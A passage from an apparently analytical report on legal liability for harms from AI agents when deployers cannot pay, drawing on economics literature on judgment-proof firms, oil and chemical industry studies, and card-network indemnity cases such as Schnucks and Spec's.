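This is an extreme version of the problem with florists and clinics. If the most dangerous users are instead the quickest to leave when the price rises, residual liability is always better than making users solely liable. So the result depends on which users are more sensitive to price. A clinic that gains $600,000 from an agent is probably less sensitive to price than a florist who gains $5,000. That difference counts against residual liability if the developer must charge them the same.

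Another difficulty arises when some users can pay for any harm and others have nothing. If all users are charged the same price, a solvent user pays for harm twice, once through the price and again through its own damages. In the clinic example, it would pay $140,000 a year towards shortfalls it would never cause.

Competing sellers will try to attract solvent users with a safer version at a different price that doesn't include the liability charge. Because users with no assets will not pay much extra for safety, sellers have to make this version safer, and more expensive, than it should be to stop those users from buying it. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is still better if enough users are poor, but that it is better to leave liability with the users alone if most of them can pay.

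Both difficulties disappear if the seller knows its customers and can charge them different prices. A developer negotiating with a hospital can ask what the agent will do and ask to see the hospital's accounts. It is less likely to do this for thousands of small customers who accept its standard terms online.

Friehe, Rössler and Schulte (2023), in *Probing the case for manufacturer liability for harms caused by judgment-proof consumers*, repeated the comparison for a single seller with no competitors. Their customers each buy at most one unit, and the seller chooses how safe to make the product and whom to serve. The results depend on what the seller knows and how its customers differ:

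| Situation | Which rule is better |
|---|---|
| The seller can see each customer's type and charge accordingly | Residual liability |
| Customers differ only in their assets, and the seller cannot see them | Residual liability, or no difference |
| Customers differ only in the harm they cause, and the seller cannot see it | Unclear |

The second result is more favourable to residual liability than Hay and Spier's. If customers alone are liable, the poorest are willing to pay the most for the product because they will bear the least of the harm, and the seller may even prefer to serve only them. Under residual liability, they become the seller's least profitable customers, because the seller must cover the damages they cannot pay.

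The third result is unclear because judgment-proof customers with equal assets all face the same maximum loss, however much harm they do. They respond identically to any price and level of safety, so the seller must serve all of them or none. Under residual liability, the seller may refuse them all, including those whose use of the product would be worthwhile. If it sells only one version, it may also make that version too safe. Friehe and colleagues show that leaving liability with customers is better in that case if the seller would serve everyone under both rules and each customer's assets at least equal the average harm.

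Ramakrishnan describes frontier AI development as dominated by a handful of companies, so neither the perfect competition model nor the monopoly model fits the AI market exactly. The case for residual liability is strongest for a specialised product such as the intake agent, whose customers all do similar work, and weaker for a general-purpose model that a developer sells to everyone on the same terms.

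A developer that owes the shortfall may also screen its customers. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) studies online platforms that connect users with both safe and harmful firms. If the harmful firms cannot pay, making the platform liable gives it a reason to charge them more, or to find and block them. But the best amount of liability may be less than the full shortfall. A platform does not receive all the benefit that firms get from using it, so too much liability can make it overspend on finding harmful ones.

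Zennyo (2023), however, finds in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* that liability for online marketplaces is less likely to benefit consumers when sellers are judgment-proof, although it does encourage platforms to screen those sellers. The injured people in his model are the sellers' own customers, so it is less informative about harm to strangers.

Extending liability can also make the firm that causes the harm less careful. Ganuza and Gomez (2004), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, describe Pitchford's (1995) work on lenders who are liable for their borrowers' accidents. These lenders charge more interest, which leaves borrowers with less to lose and makes accidents more likely. A higher licence fee could have the same effect on a clinic. Hay and Spier do not deduct the price from the user's assets, so they leave out this effect, which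 is reasonable when accidents are rare. In the clinic example, an extra $220,000 in fees would reduce the clinic's assets from $3 million to $2.78 million in the first year, and the clinic was not reviewing anyway.

Ganuza and Gomez also cite Boyd and Ingberman (1997), who found that extended liability can lead firms to choose larger partners over smaller or more specialised ones. A developer that must pay what the deployer cannot has a similar reason to prefer hospital chains to independent clinics.

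Hay and Spier leave open who should be liable in longer supply chains. Their model has one manufacturer, but they ask whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, the fuel and the rented truck should all have been liable for the Oklahoma City bombing. If there were an integrator with $1 million between the clinic and the developer, it could pay only $1 million of the $7 million shortfall. Someone would still have to decide whether the developer, or perhaps the company that rents it computing power, should pay the other $6 million.

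### What an indemnity from a poor clinic is worth

Even if a clinic has promised to cover all of the developer's losses, the developer cannot recover more than the clinic can pay. A clinic with $3 million can cover at most that much of a $10 million judgment. Who bears the remaining $7 million depends on whether the patient has a good claim against the developer.

| Whom the patient can sue | Clinic pays | Developer pays | Patient bears |
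|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, and the clinic has given a general indemnity | $3 million | $7 million | $0 |
| The developer only, and there is no indemnity | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| The clinic only, with or without an indemnity | $3 million | $0 | $7 million |

In the first case, the contract and tort law divide damages the same way residual liability does. The developer has not promised to pay the shortfall, but the patient can still claim it from the developer. If the developer understands this, it will raise its fee and build in the check, as Hay and Spier predict. If it believes the indemnity has removed its risk, it will undercharge each clinic by $280,000 a year and discover the mistake only when a patient wins a large judgment.

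In the last case, the indemnity changes nothing, because the developer has no liability to pass on. For patients of a clinic that cannot pay, it therefore matters most whether tort law makes the developer liable, and this may vary from one error to the next. Under negligence law, for example, the developer may owe nothing for an error that careful testing would not have prevented.

If the developer is liable for only half of all errors, whether or not it builds in the check, the check saves it $70,000 a year, less than the $80,000 it costs. If clinics cannot see the check, the developer will leave it out unless it is liable for more than 57% of errors. If clinics can see it, each will pay up to $60,000 for the protection, and liability for about one error in seven is enough to make the developer include it. A court might also decide that leaving out such a check was itself careless, which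 would give the developer a much stronger reason to include it.

American courts have disagreed about a similar question, whether Amazon is strictly liable for defects in goods that other companies sell through it. Hua and Spier summarise the cases. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was not strictly liable, because it was not a traditional seller of those goods. In 2020 a California court held that it could be strictly liable for a defective laptop battery that another company sold but Amazon stored and shipped. In 2021 a California court held it strictly liable for a hoverboard that an overseas seller had sent directly to the customer, partly because Amazon could reduce accidents cheaply. A developer could face the same argument, but only if courts treat its software as a product.

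A developer that expects to pay the shortfall can refuse to sell to clinics with few assets. Shavell considers a legal version of this, a minimum level of assets for anyone carrying on a risky activity. He finds it crude because it excludes people who could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst accident. A $10 million minimum would exclude Clinic A if it had $3 million, although the agent is worth $600,000 a year to it and the expected harm with review is $100,000. A developer could instead ask for insurance, or for proof that a nurse is reviewing the transcripts.

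### Whether negligence gives poor firms better incentives

Shavell's model provides an argument against strict liability for firms close to insolvency. A firm that takes due care avoids liability under negligence, but under strict liability it only becomes less likely to owe damages. Firms therefore gain more from taking due care under negligence, which can lead some of them to take it when strict liability would not.

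Ramakrishnan applies this to a hypothetical AI developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion with the safer release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the larger profit. Under negligence, a jury might find that the developer took reasonable care if it chose the safer release, in which case it would keep its assets.

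He adds a more detailed example of a developer that has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm. The first three columns below give his figures, and the last two follow from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
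| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive measures, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic ones. Ramakrishnan writes that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive measures, depending on how closely it expects courts to follow the reductions in risk.

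His figures support only half of this. If courts require the advanced measures, the developer will spend $50 million on them to escape an expected cost of $60 million. But it will not spend $200 million on the comprehensive measures if courts require those. It expects to lose only $100 million even with no precautions, so the comprehensive measures would not be worth their cost to it, whatever it expects courts to do. Its assets would have to exceed $30 billion before negligence could lead it to take them, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

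A lower standard can therefore produce more care. Ganuza and Gomez prove this in general for injurers with limited assets. The best standard is either the ideal level of care or the highest level that the injurer would rather meet than ignore, whichever is lower. In Ramakrishnan's example, the injurer takes only the basic measures if the court demands the comprehensive ones, but takes the advanced measures if the court demands those.

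A company's leaders may have more at stake than the calculation includes. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that good testing offers some protection from ruin under negligence, but cannot tell them this under strict liability. Executives also care about their jobs and reputations, which a bankruptcy would damage regardless of the company's assets.

Causation is another weak point in the argument. A careless firm is normally liable only for harm that its carelessness caused. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2014) explain in *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* that the advantage of negligence depends on how courts apply this requirement.

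Under strict liability, a clinic with $4 million in assets expects to pay $160,000 a year without review and $190,000 with it, so it skips the review. Under negligence, this clinic would pay $150,000 for the review and have no liability. If clinics that skip review are liable for every error, skipping it would still cost this clinic $160,000, so it reviews. Clinics therefore start to review at $3.75 million in assets under negligence, compared with $5 million under strict liability.

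But review would have caught only three out of four errors at a careless clinic. If courts could identify those errors and made the clinic pay only for them, skipping the review would cost it 3% of $4 million, or $120,000. The clinic would then skip the review, and the threshold would return to $5 million. Negligence would no longer lead poor clinics to take more care than strict liability does.

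Courts usually cannot tell such errors apart. Stremitzer and Tabbach report that courts often award full damages when the cause is uncertain, which preserves the advantage. They recommend *proportional liability*, under which a careless injurer always pays, but only for the share of the harm that carelessness probably caused. The clinic would owe 75% of $10 million, or $7.5 million. That is still more than it owns, so its expected loss is $160,000, the same as under full damages, and it chooses to review.

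In *Soft Negligence And Cause In Fact*, Dari-Mattiacci (2004) makes a related objection to Ganuza and Gomez. He argues that once a court considers causation, lower standards increase care only when care reduces the size of an accident, not when it reduces the chance of one. His objection applies to Ramakrishnan's $200 billion example, where the measures reduce the chance of disaster, but not to the trillion-dollar example, where the safer release makes the disaster smaller. Stremitzer and Tabbach reply that the objection holds only if courts can tell exactly which accidents carelessness caused.

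Researchers disagree about whether negligence is better for firms with few assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence if care costs money. Miceli and Segerson also allow for this cost, but find that negligence produces the right amount of care over a wider range of assets than strict liability does. Both findings can be true, because a strictly liable firm may spend too much on care. On the clinics' figures, review costs too small a share of their assets to change the comparison.

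If all three clinics had $4 million, they would all deploy without review under strict liability, for a total loss of $100,000 a year. Under negligence, with full damages for careless clinics, they would all deploy with review, for a total gain of $350,000 a year. Clinic C would still be using an agent that does slightly more harm than good, but the benefit of the extra care would far outweigh that harm.

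A general indemnity can remove this advantage. Suppose negligence law makes a clinic liable only if it skips the review, and makes the developer liable for the errors that a careful reviewer misses. Without an indemnity, a clinic with $4 million in assets pays only the $150,000 cost of review. With an indemnity, it must also repay the developer for the missed errors, which raises its expected cost with review to $190,000. Its expected cost without review is still $160,000, because it cannot lose more than its $4 million. The clinic therefore stops reviewing, and the risk to its patients rises from 1% to 4%.

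This happens only to clinics with assets between $3.75 million and $5 million. Poorer clinics do not review in either case, and richer ones review in both. For clinics in this range, contractual strict liability reduces care instead of increasing it as intended. The developer could avoid this by releasing a clinic from the indemnity once the clinic had done an agreed amount of review, but the developer would need a way to verify the review.

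## Whether firms move risky work to small companies

The earlier examples treated each clinic's assets as fixed, but a business can also hire a company with fewer assets to do its risky work. A hospital group with $50 million could hire a contractor with $500,000 to run its intake agent. If an error then caused a patient $10 million in losses and she could sue only the contractor, she would bear at least $9.5 million of them. Liability would have changed which firm runs the agent without making anyone more careful.

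### Why small firms do risky work

Some small firms enter a risky business because they have little to lose. A solvent clinic that uses the intake agent with review expects to pay $250,000 a year for review and damages. A contractor with $500,000 and no insurance would skip the review and expect to lose $20,000 a year (4% of $500,000). It could do the same work for $230,000 a year less, even if no large company had planned to move the work there.

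Such contractors could also undo the drop in deployment that strict liability is supposed to cause. Clinic C gives up the agent when it must pay for every error. But if patients could sue only the contractor, Clinic C could buy the service from it, and the two firms together would gain $180,000 a year. Society would lose $200,000, because the agent would run without review and cause $400,000 of expected harm.

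Large firms may also deliberately place risk in a small company, by hiring a contractor or setting up a *subsidiary* (a company they own). The parent firm normally loses no more than it has put into the subsidiary. Courts sometimes make the owner pay anyway, which lawyers call "piercing the corporate veil", but they are reluctant to do so. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case about a taxi owner who had split his fleet among several companies, New York's highest court held that each company having too little money was not enough reason to make him pay.

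Outsiders may find it hard to tell ordinary outsourcing from outsourcing meant to avoid liability. A contractor that handles intake for 200 clinics may have better software and more experienced nurses than any one of them, and a clinic might hire it for that reason alone. Patients would then be safer, although any the contractor did injure might still go uncompensated.

Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations by counting small firms. Better evidence comes from cases where liability changed for only some firms and researchers could see which firms then did the risky work.

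### Small firms in hazardous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to cause disease, such as workers' exposure to harmful substances. The damages are large, and the delay gives a company time to arrange its affairs so that it never pays them. Ringleb and Wiggins compared the growth in small companies between 1967 and 1980 across more and less hazardous industries, and linked the entry of small companies into risky sectors to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes their estimate that the wish to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by roughly 20%.

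That is a very large effect, and the evidence for it is indirect because Ringleb and Wiggins counted firms and did not follow particular tasks from a large company to a small one. New federal rules on workplace safety and pollution also took effect in the early 1970s, and these may have favoured small firms for reasons unrelated to liability.

Many American states have "mini-Superfund" laws, which make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, and some of these laws impose strict liability. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared unintended releases across states and over time, and found that strict liability made them rarer and less severe. But in the states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Small firms caused a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine under strict liability. For halogenated solvents,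 the liability rule did not help explain spills once the number and type of factories in the state were taken into account.

In an earlier version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, the overall reduction appears only when the statistical model accounts for the possibility that states with many spills are more likely to adopt strict liability. According to that version, small firms may have taken on riskier processes without becoming more numerous, which fits poorly with a 20% increase in small companies.

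The clearest evidence on small firms comes from Texas oil and gas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a rule that required each producer to post a bond, a financial guarantee against environmental costs. This made it harder for producers to escape those costs through bankruptcy. The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose to comply late. Boomhower could therefore compare firms already under the rule with similar firms not yet covered by it.

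Most of these producers were tiny, with four fifths earning less than about $1.05 million a year in 2010 dollars. The table uses estimates from Boomhower's online appendix of the share of established firms that left the industry in the year before the rule took effect and in the year it took effect.

| Size of firm | Left in the year before | Left in the year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
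| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Across all firms, the rule raised the yearly exit rate from roughly 11% to 16%. The small firms that stayed produced about 5% less oil and gas after posting a bond, and Boomhower found no such drop around licence renewals in other years.

Safety also improved after the rule. Small firms that left the industry had abandoned about nine unplugged wells for every 100 leases they had operated before the rule, and about three afterwards. Violations of environmental rules fell by about 23%. Both results compare Texas before and after the rule, so another change at the time could have contributed. But *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports no meaningful change in large drillers' violations of water protection rules,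 which makes a statewide cause less likely.

Most of the small firms' production passed to larger companies with better environmental records, and some high-cost production stopped. Boomhower thinks the social cost of the production that stopped may have exceeded its benefit, which would make it the oil industry's equivalent of Clinic C. The study is strong evidence that some small firms survive in risky work because they would never have to pay for the damage, but it does not show that larger companies had put them in that work.

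### Whether large companies hand the risk to contractors

Brooks tested that claim on oil shipping, beginning with a model of when a large firm gains from using a contractor that cannot pay full damages for an accident. Using such a contractor saves the two firms money only if the victim cannot recover the rest from the large firm. A contractor that cannot pay in full also takes less care, which raises the number of accidents the large firm might have to pay for.

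The same reasoning applies to the hospital group and its contractor. If the group runs the agent itself with review, its expected cost is $250,000 a year. Suppose instead that it hires the contractor with $500,000, cannot check whether the contractor reviews anything, and has a chance *q* of having to pay the unpaid damages after an error. The two firms' combined expected cost is then

$20,000 + *q* × $380,000

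Hiring the contractor pays only if *q* is below about 61%. If the harm from an error doubled to $20 million, this threshold would fall to about 42%. In Brooks's own example, doubling the damages lowers the threshold from 70% to 57%. Higher liability can therefore make a large firm keep risky work in-house if it might have to pay for its contractor's accidents.

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the liability of tanker owners and operators and let states add their own rules. According to Brooks, 20 of the 23 coastal states set no limit on corporate liability. Shipowners warned that responsible carriers would leave American waters to single-ship companies with few assets.

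Large oil companies seem to have done the opposite and carried more oil themselves. The majors, Brooks's term for roughly the 20 largest oil companies, carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and about 67% from 1992 onwards. In the United Kingdom, where liability for spills did not change much, the majors' domestic tanker shipments rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year. The equivalent American shipments rose by 114%. The majors could have gone on hiring independent carriers, most of which stayed in the American market and did not raise their rates for long.

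The timing of this change is odd because the majors' cargo more than doubled during 1990, though the Act became law only in August of that year, and their share of the American tanker fleet stayed at about 30% until 1992. The majors may have acted early and chartered other firms' ships. But a jump that large in one year could also come from a change in how the records listed each ship's operator, and Brooks's checks mostly use the same records.

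Brooks also counted the majors' subsidiaries as part of the majors. After the Act, many majors moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unlike their own. Exxon renamed its shipping company Sea-River, for example, but denied that it was trying to avoid liability. The data are therefore evidence against a shift to outside contractors, but the majors may still have reduced what a victim could collect by using subsidiaries.

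Liability has encouraged outsourcing in some other industries. Brooks cites research by Rebitzer on petrochemical plants, where the rules on employers' liability led large companies to let contractors train and supervise some of the workers. The large companies were often better at both tasks, but a firm that keeps control over a contractor's work can become liable for it. In one case Brooks describes, an American court allowed a negligence claim to proceed against Standard Oil largely because the company had given its contractors safety manuals.

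A company can also sell a risky asset outright. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed sales of American oil and gas wells. Low-earning wells are sold especially often and tend to go to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, they produce about as much as similar wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. The news outlet Capital & Main describes wells passing through smaller and smaller companies until the last one goes bankrupt and the government pays for the clean-up.

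If small firms bought old wells only because they could run them better, one might expect output to rise. But a small firm could have lower running costs even if output does not rise, so skill and avoiding clean-up costs may both play a part.

### What parents do when a subsidiary holds the risk

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied what happens to safety when a parent company becomes less likely to pay for its subsidiary's pollution. The federal Superfund law lets the US Environmental Protection Agency make the owners or operators of a toxic site pay for its cleanup. Some federal appeals courts used to hold a parent liable as an operator if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others held it liable only if they could pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. After that,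 a parent was liable as an operator only if it had itself run the polluting facility.

The ruling gave parent companies more protection in about half of the country and changed little in the rest. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas from 1994 to 2003, using reports that the plants of 6,953 parent companies filed with the Environmental Protection Agency. They could compare plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemical.

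Where parent companies gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other plants. Production changes that would cut pollution became 15% to 17% less common. Output and employment did not measurably change, so Akey and Appel attribute the extra pollution to less spending on prevention. The ruling thus lowered the care level without measurably changing the activity level. The increase came mostly from subsidiaries in weaker financial condition, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts, and plants without a parent company showed no increase.

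The subsidiaries also became less able to pay. The share with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.3%. Akey and Appel could not establish whether more of them closed.

The size of the pollution effect is less certain than its direction. Plants reported their own emissions. Each record covers one chemical at one plant in one year, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, which makes a percentage change hard to interpret. The effect remained when Akey and Appel looked only at plants that had polluted the ground before the ruling.

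These plants were already in subsidiaries in 1998, so the study does not explain why companies had put them there. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research by Lee and Bansal on that question. They examined about 7,400 businesses belonging to the 67 largest American chemical groups and concluded that the groups place their most polluting work in subsidiaries. This pattern is consistent with deliberate risk-shifting but does not establish it, because companies also create subsidiaries for tax reasons or acquire them by buying other firms, and a factory pollutes more than an office whoever owns it.

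### How common judgment-proofing is

Lawyers have argued since the 1990s about whether companies routinely arrange their affairs this way. *The Death of Liability* (LoPucki, 1996) argued that American businesses were making themselves judgment-proof and that this would eventually defeat the whole liability system. Courts can collect damages only from property the defendant owns, and a company can do business without owning much.

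One of the strategies LoPucki describes uses secured debt, which gives a lender first claim on the borrower's property. A clinic with $3 million in assets could borrow $2.5 million against them and pay the money out to its owners. After the lender was repaid, $500,000 would be left for an injured patient. A company can also keep its buildings and equipment in one subsidiary and its risky operations in another, or move assets abroad. LoPucki thought computers had made such arrangements cheap by reducing the cost of keeping separate records, and that competition would push more firms to adopt them.

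*Corporate judgment proofing* (White, 1998) responds to LoPucki, who, in White's summary, saw businesses as poker players who no longer had to put "chips in the pot". A company trying to have nothing worth suing for would be expected to borrow heavily against its property and buy little liability insurance. White tested LoPucki's view using Compustat, a database of company accounts, to see how much secured debt companies carried and how their assets compared with their liabilities. He also considered how companies used insurance.

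White's data come from Compustat, which mainly covers public companies. Their accounts normally combine a parent with its subsidiaries, so the data can show that a whole group has enough money without showing whether a victim can collect it. The data also leave out most small private firms, which may be judgment-proof without any deliberate strategy.

Later evidence supports White's view that large companies still pay. In 1997, 48% of more than 900 public companies in Akey and Appel's data disclosed that they were cleaning up a polluted site. The oil companies Brooks studied took on more of the shipping risk when liability rose. But the response to *Bestfoods* supports a weaker version of LoPucki's claim, namely that companies spend less on safety when the law lets them leave a loss in a subsidiary. Bankruptcy also limits what the largest firms pay. The Environmental Protection Agency claimed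 $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but recovered only a fraction of each claim after the companies filed for bankruptcy.

Together, the studies suggest to us that liability still has force but is weakest at small firms and thinly funded subsidiaries. A contract that passes every loss down the chain moves losses towards those firms.

### What carries over to AI

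These studies cover oil, chemicals and manufacturing, not AI, so they cannot show whether liability has already moved AI work to small companies. The map of the AI supply chain by Cen and colleagues probably undercounts small deployers, so it cannot show what share of risky AI work they do now or how many could pay a serious claim.

Some features of AI should make the problem worse than it is in oil. A small driller owns wells and equipment that a creditor can seize. A contractor that runs the intake agent can license it for $60,000 a year, rent computers, and own almost nothing. If a patient sued, the contractor's owners could close the company and start another with the same staff and a new licence. The old company would still have to indemnify the developer but would have nothing to pay with.

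A hospital group could also avoid the indemnity by having a contractor or a new subsidiary sign the licence in its place. A developer that negotiates its contracts can ask for proof of assets or for a parent guarantee, in which the parent promises to pay if its subsidiary cannot.

Delay should matter less for many AI errors than it did for the diseases Ringleb and Wiggins studied. A patient with chest pain who ends up in the wrong queue will often learn of the harm within days, before the contractor has had time to close. But if an agent misjudged which patients needed a cancer test, the harm could go unnoticed for years, and the contractor would have more to gain from closing in the meantime.

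Whether a large deployer gains by hiring such a contractor depends on *q*, the probability in Brooks's model that it has to pay anyway. For an English hospital that owes its patients a non-delegable duty, *q* is probably high whenever the contractor was careless. In the United States, Brooks explains, a firm is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence. The exceptions include inherently dangerous work, work that the firm controls, and the choice of an incompetent contractor. In 1977 one federal appeals court treated a contractor's lack of money as a form of incompetence, but it abandoned that view in 1993. Because control can make a firm liable, a hospital group's lawyers might advise it to stay out of the contractor's review process, as the petrochemical companies stayed out of training, even if its own nurses would catch more errors.

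Reputation gives firms a reason not to move risky work to small companies. Patients know the hospital's name and not the contractor's, so the hospital may lose patients over an error for which it owes no damages. Insurers at Lloyd's of London claimed that Exxon had spent $2 billion protecting its image after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Oil companies that kept hiring independent carriers set up costly inspections of the ships they used. A large hospital group could similarly demand to see a contractor's accounts and samples of its reviewed transcripts. A business whose AI agent mostly affects strangers has less reason to check its contractors this way.

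We therefore think small firms with little to lose are more likely to enter the market than large deployers are to shift risk deliberately. A small firm can enter without a large partner or a plan to shift risk, and if it has no parent company, a court ruling that made parents pay for their subsidiaries would not affect it. Researchers could test this as Boomhower did, by finding a date on which some deployers lost the ability to avoid paying claims before others did. They would need to know which firms run AI agents, what those firms own and how often their agents cause harm. Boomhower got much of the equivalent information from Texas state records.

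## How indemnities have worked in software and payment contracts

When several firms stand between a developer and an injured person, each has a contract with the next. An *indemnity cascade* is a series of contracts in which each firm passes the same loss down to the next. Courts have barely begun to address AI cascades, but businesses have fought over similar chains in card payments and ordinary software for more than a decade.

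### How a claim moves along the chain

Suppose an integrator with $1 million in assets licenses a model, builds the intake agent and sells it to a clinic for $60,000 a year. The integrator has promised to cover any third-party claim against the developer. The agent injures a patient, who sues the developer and wins $10 million. The developer demands the money from the integrator, which can pay in full only by collecting from the clinic.

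How much of the loss then shifts to the clinic depends on what the clinic promised and what it owns. The table covers cases in which everything the clinic pays reaches the developer and, except in the last row, the clinic can pay in full.

| The clinic's position | Clinic pays | Integrator pays | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave the same indemnity as the integrator | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
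| It promised to cover only its own rule-breaking, and broke no rule | $0 | $1 million | $9 million |
| It capped its indemnity at $2 million | $2 million | $1 million | $7 million |
| It excluded indirect losses, and the court treats this loss as indirect | $0 | $1 million | $9 million |
| It gave the same indemnity as the integrator but has only $3 million | $3 million | $1 million | $6 million |

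If the integrator goes bankrupt, its other creditors may take a share of the clinic's payment, so the developer could do worse than this.

A dispute over the cause can also delay the claim. The integrator might blame the way the clinic set up the agent, while the clinic blames an update to the model. If the clinic promised to cover only errors it caused, it will probably pay nothing until a court decides. Passing a loss through two contracts can take two lawsuits. If each side spent $250,000 per lawsuit, the firms would spend $1 million deciding who bears the $10 million loss. They might not bother to sue over a much smaller one.

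Losses are harder to pass up the chain. If the patient sues the clinic instead, the clinic pays her and claims against the integrator, whose contract caps its liability at a year's fees, so the clinic recovers $60,000. The integrator has lost only that amount and can claim no more than that from the developer, even if a flaw in the model caused the error. Unless the clinic has its own tort claim against the developer, the lowest cap in the chain limits what anyone can recover further up.

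Indemnities along a supply chain fail to match partly because each pair of firms signs its own contract. An integrator usually accepts the developer's standard terms, but a hospital's lawyers will cut down any indemnity the integrator asks for. The integrator then owes its supplier more indemnity than its customer owes it. Terms also change, as OpenAI's indemnity has, and a customer may still be on an old contract when its supplier signs a new one.

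One mismatch can affect many customers. An integrator that sells to 40 clinics, all of which review the agent's work, has about a 33% chance each year of at least one serious error. If the clinics' indemnities do not cover that error, it bankrupts the integrator, which then cannot keep its promise to the developer for any of the 40 clinics.

### How card networks pass on the cost of a data breach

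When hackers steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards have to refund fraudulent charges and replace the cards. Visa and Mastercard have rules for moving these costs to the shop's side of the payment system. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explained how these rules work in *Paymentech, L.L.C. v. Landry's Incorporated* (2023).

Visa and Mastercard have contracts with the banks but none with merchants. An *acquiring bank* gives a merchant access to the card networks, often through a processing company. After a breach, the loss moves as follows:

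1. The network decides whether the breach qualifies and how much to charge. The charge is called an assessment.
2. The acquiring bank pays the assessment, and the network distributes the money to the banks that issued the cards.
3. The acquiring bank claims the money from the processor, if there is one.
4. The processor or the bank claims it from the merchant under their contract.

The card networks' rules make the acquiring bank responsible for its merchant's conduct, however careful the bank was, but only if someone broke PCI DSS, the industry's security standard. The merchant's promise can be broader. In the Landry's case, the merchant agreed to cover assessments resulting from a rule violation or from any "compromise" of card data, and the second condition did not, on its face, require a violation.

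This system resembles residual liability. The issuing banks collect from an acquiring bank, which can usually pay, and the acquiring bank bears whatever it cannot recover from the merchant. The acquiring bank so has a reason to screen merchants and check how well they protect card data. Visa also limits an acquiring bank's total exposure and can impose an alternative if the full charge would be catastrophic.

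Payment processors can collect on an indemnity more easily than AI developers can, because customers' card payments pass through the processor on their way to the merchant and the processor can withhold some of the money. According to the trial court in the Schnucks case below, the Eastern District of Missouri, the contract let the processor build up a reserve from the merchant's card sales to offset what the merchant owed under its indemnity. An AI developer receives a fee from the clinic but holds none of the clinic's income, so it would have to sue for the $10 million or ask for a deposit in advance.

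### Three merchants and three results

Schnucks, a grocery chain, suffered a cyber-attack in March 2013. Mastercard charged the acquiring bank, Citicorp, for the issuing banks' losses. Citicorp used Mastercard's figures to estimate what Visa would charge. The processor, First Data, then set up a reserve account, and First Data and Citicorp withheld more than $500,000 from Schnucks's card sales.

One of the contract documents required Schnucks to pay for "Data Compromise Losses", defined to include losses, assessments and reimbursements to issuing banks. Another limited each side's liability to $500,000 for any cause, with exceptions for "third party fees" and for "fees, fines or penalties" from the card networks. First Data argued that the cap did not apply because the assessments fell within the exceptions.

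The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *Schnuck Markets, Inc. v. First Data Merchant Services Corp* (2017). It reasoned that a fee pays for a service and a fine punishes, whereas the assessments compensated banks for a loss. It added that the drafters had used much broader words elsewhere and could have repeated them in the exceptions. Schnucks therefore owed $500,000, plus a Visa fine and a Mastercard case-management fee. First Data and Citicorp complained that this made them Schnucks's insurers, but the court replied that they had chosen to vouch for the merchant's security, and that a cap broader than they now wished was not commercially unreasonable.

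First Data did worse in the Sixth Circuit's *Spec's Family Partners v. First Data Merchant Servs* (2019). In 2012 and 2013, attackers installed malware on the payment system of Spec's, a Texas liquor store chain. They compromised more than 550,000 cards, according to Manatt's *Cincinnati Court Rules Against Merchant Services Company Over Data Breach Fines*. An investigation found that Spec's had not followed the security standard. Visa and Mastercard charged Citicorp, which charged First Data. First Data then began withholding Spec's card receipts and eventually kept $6.2 million.

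Spec's had agreed to indemnify First Data for losses from breaking the card networks' rules. But the contract also said that neither party would owe the other "consequential" losses, which under Tennessee law are natural but not necessary results of a breach of contract. The court held that the assessments were consequential, because a merchant with poor security might never be hacked, and the networks could choose not to charge for a data breach. The exclusion therefore applied despite the indemnity. First Data had to return the money with interest, and the court held that First Data, not Spec's, had committed the first serious breach of contract.

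Spec's had broken the rules but paid none of the $6.2 million. Its only penalty in the opinion is a separate $10,000 Visa fine. The law firm Frost Brown Todd says the decision departs from the common assumption that merchants bear all such losses, and advises firms throughout the chain to reread their contracts. The court did not recommend the opinion for full publication, which limits its weight as precedent.

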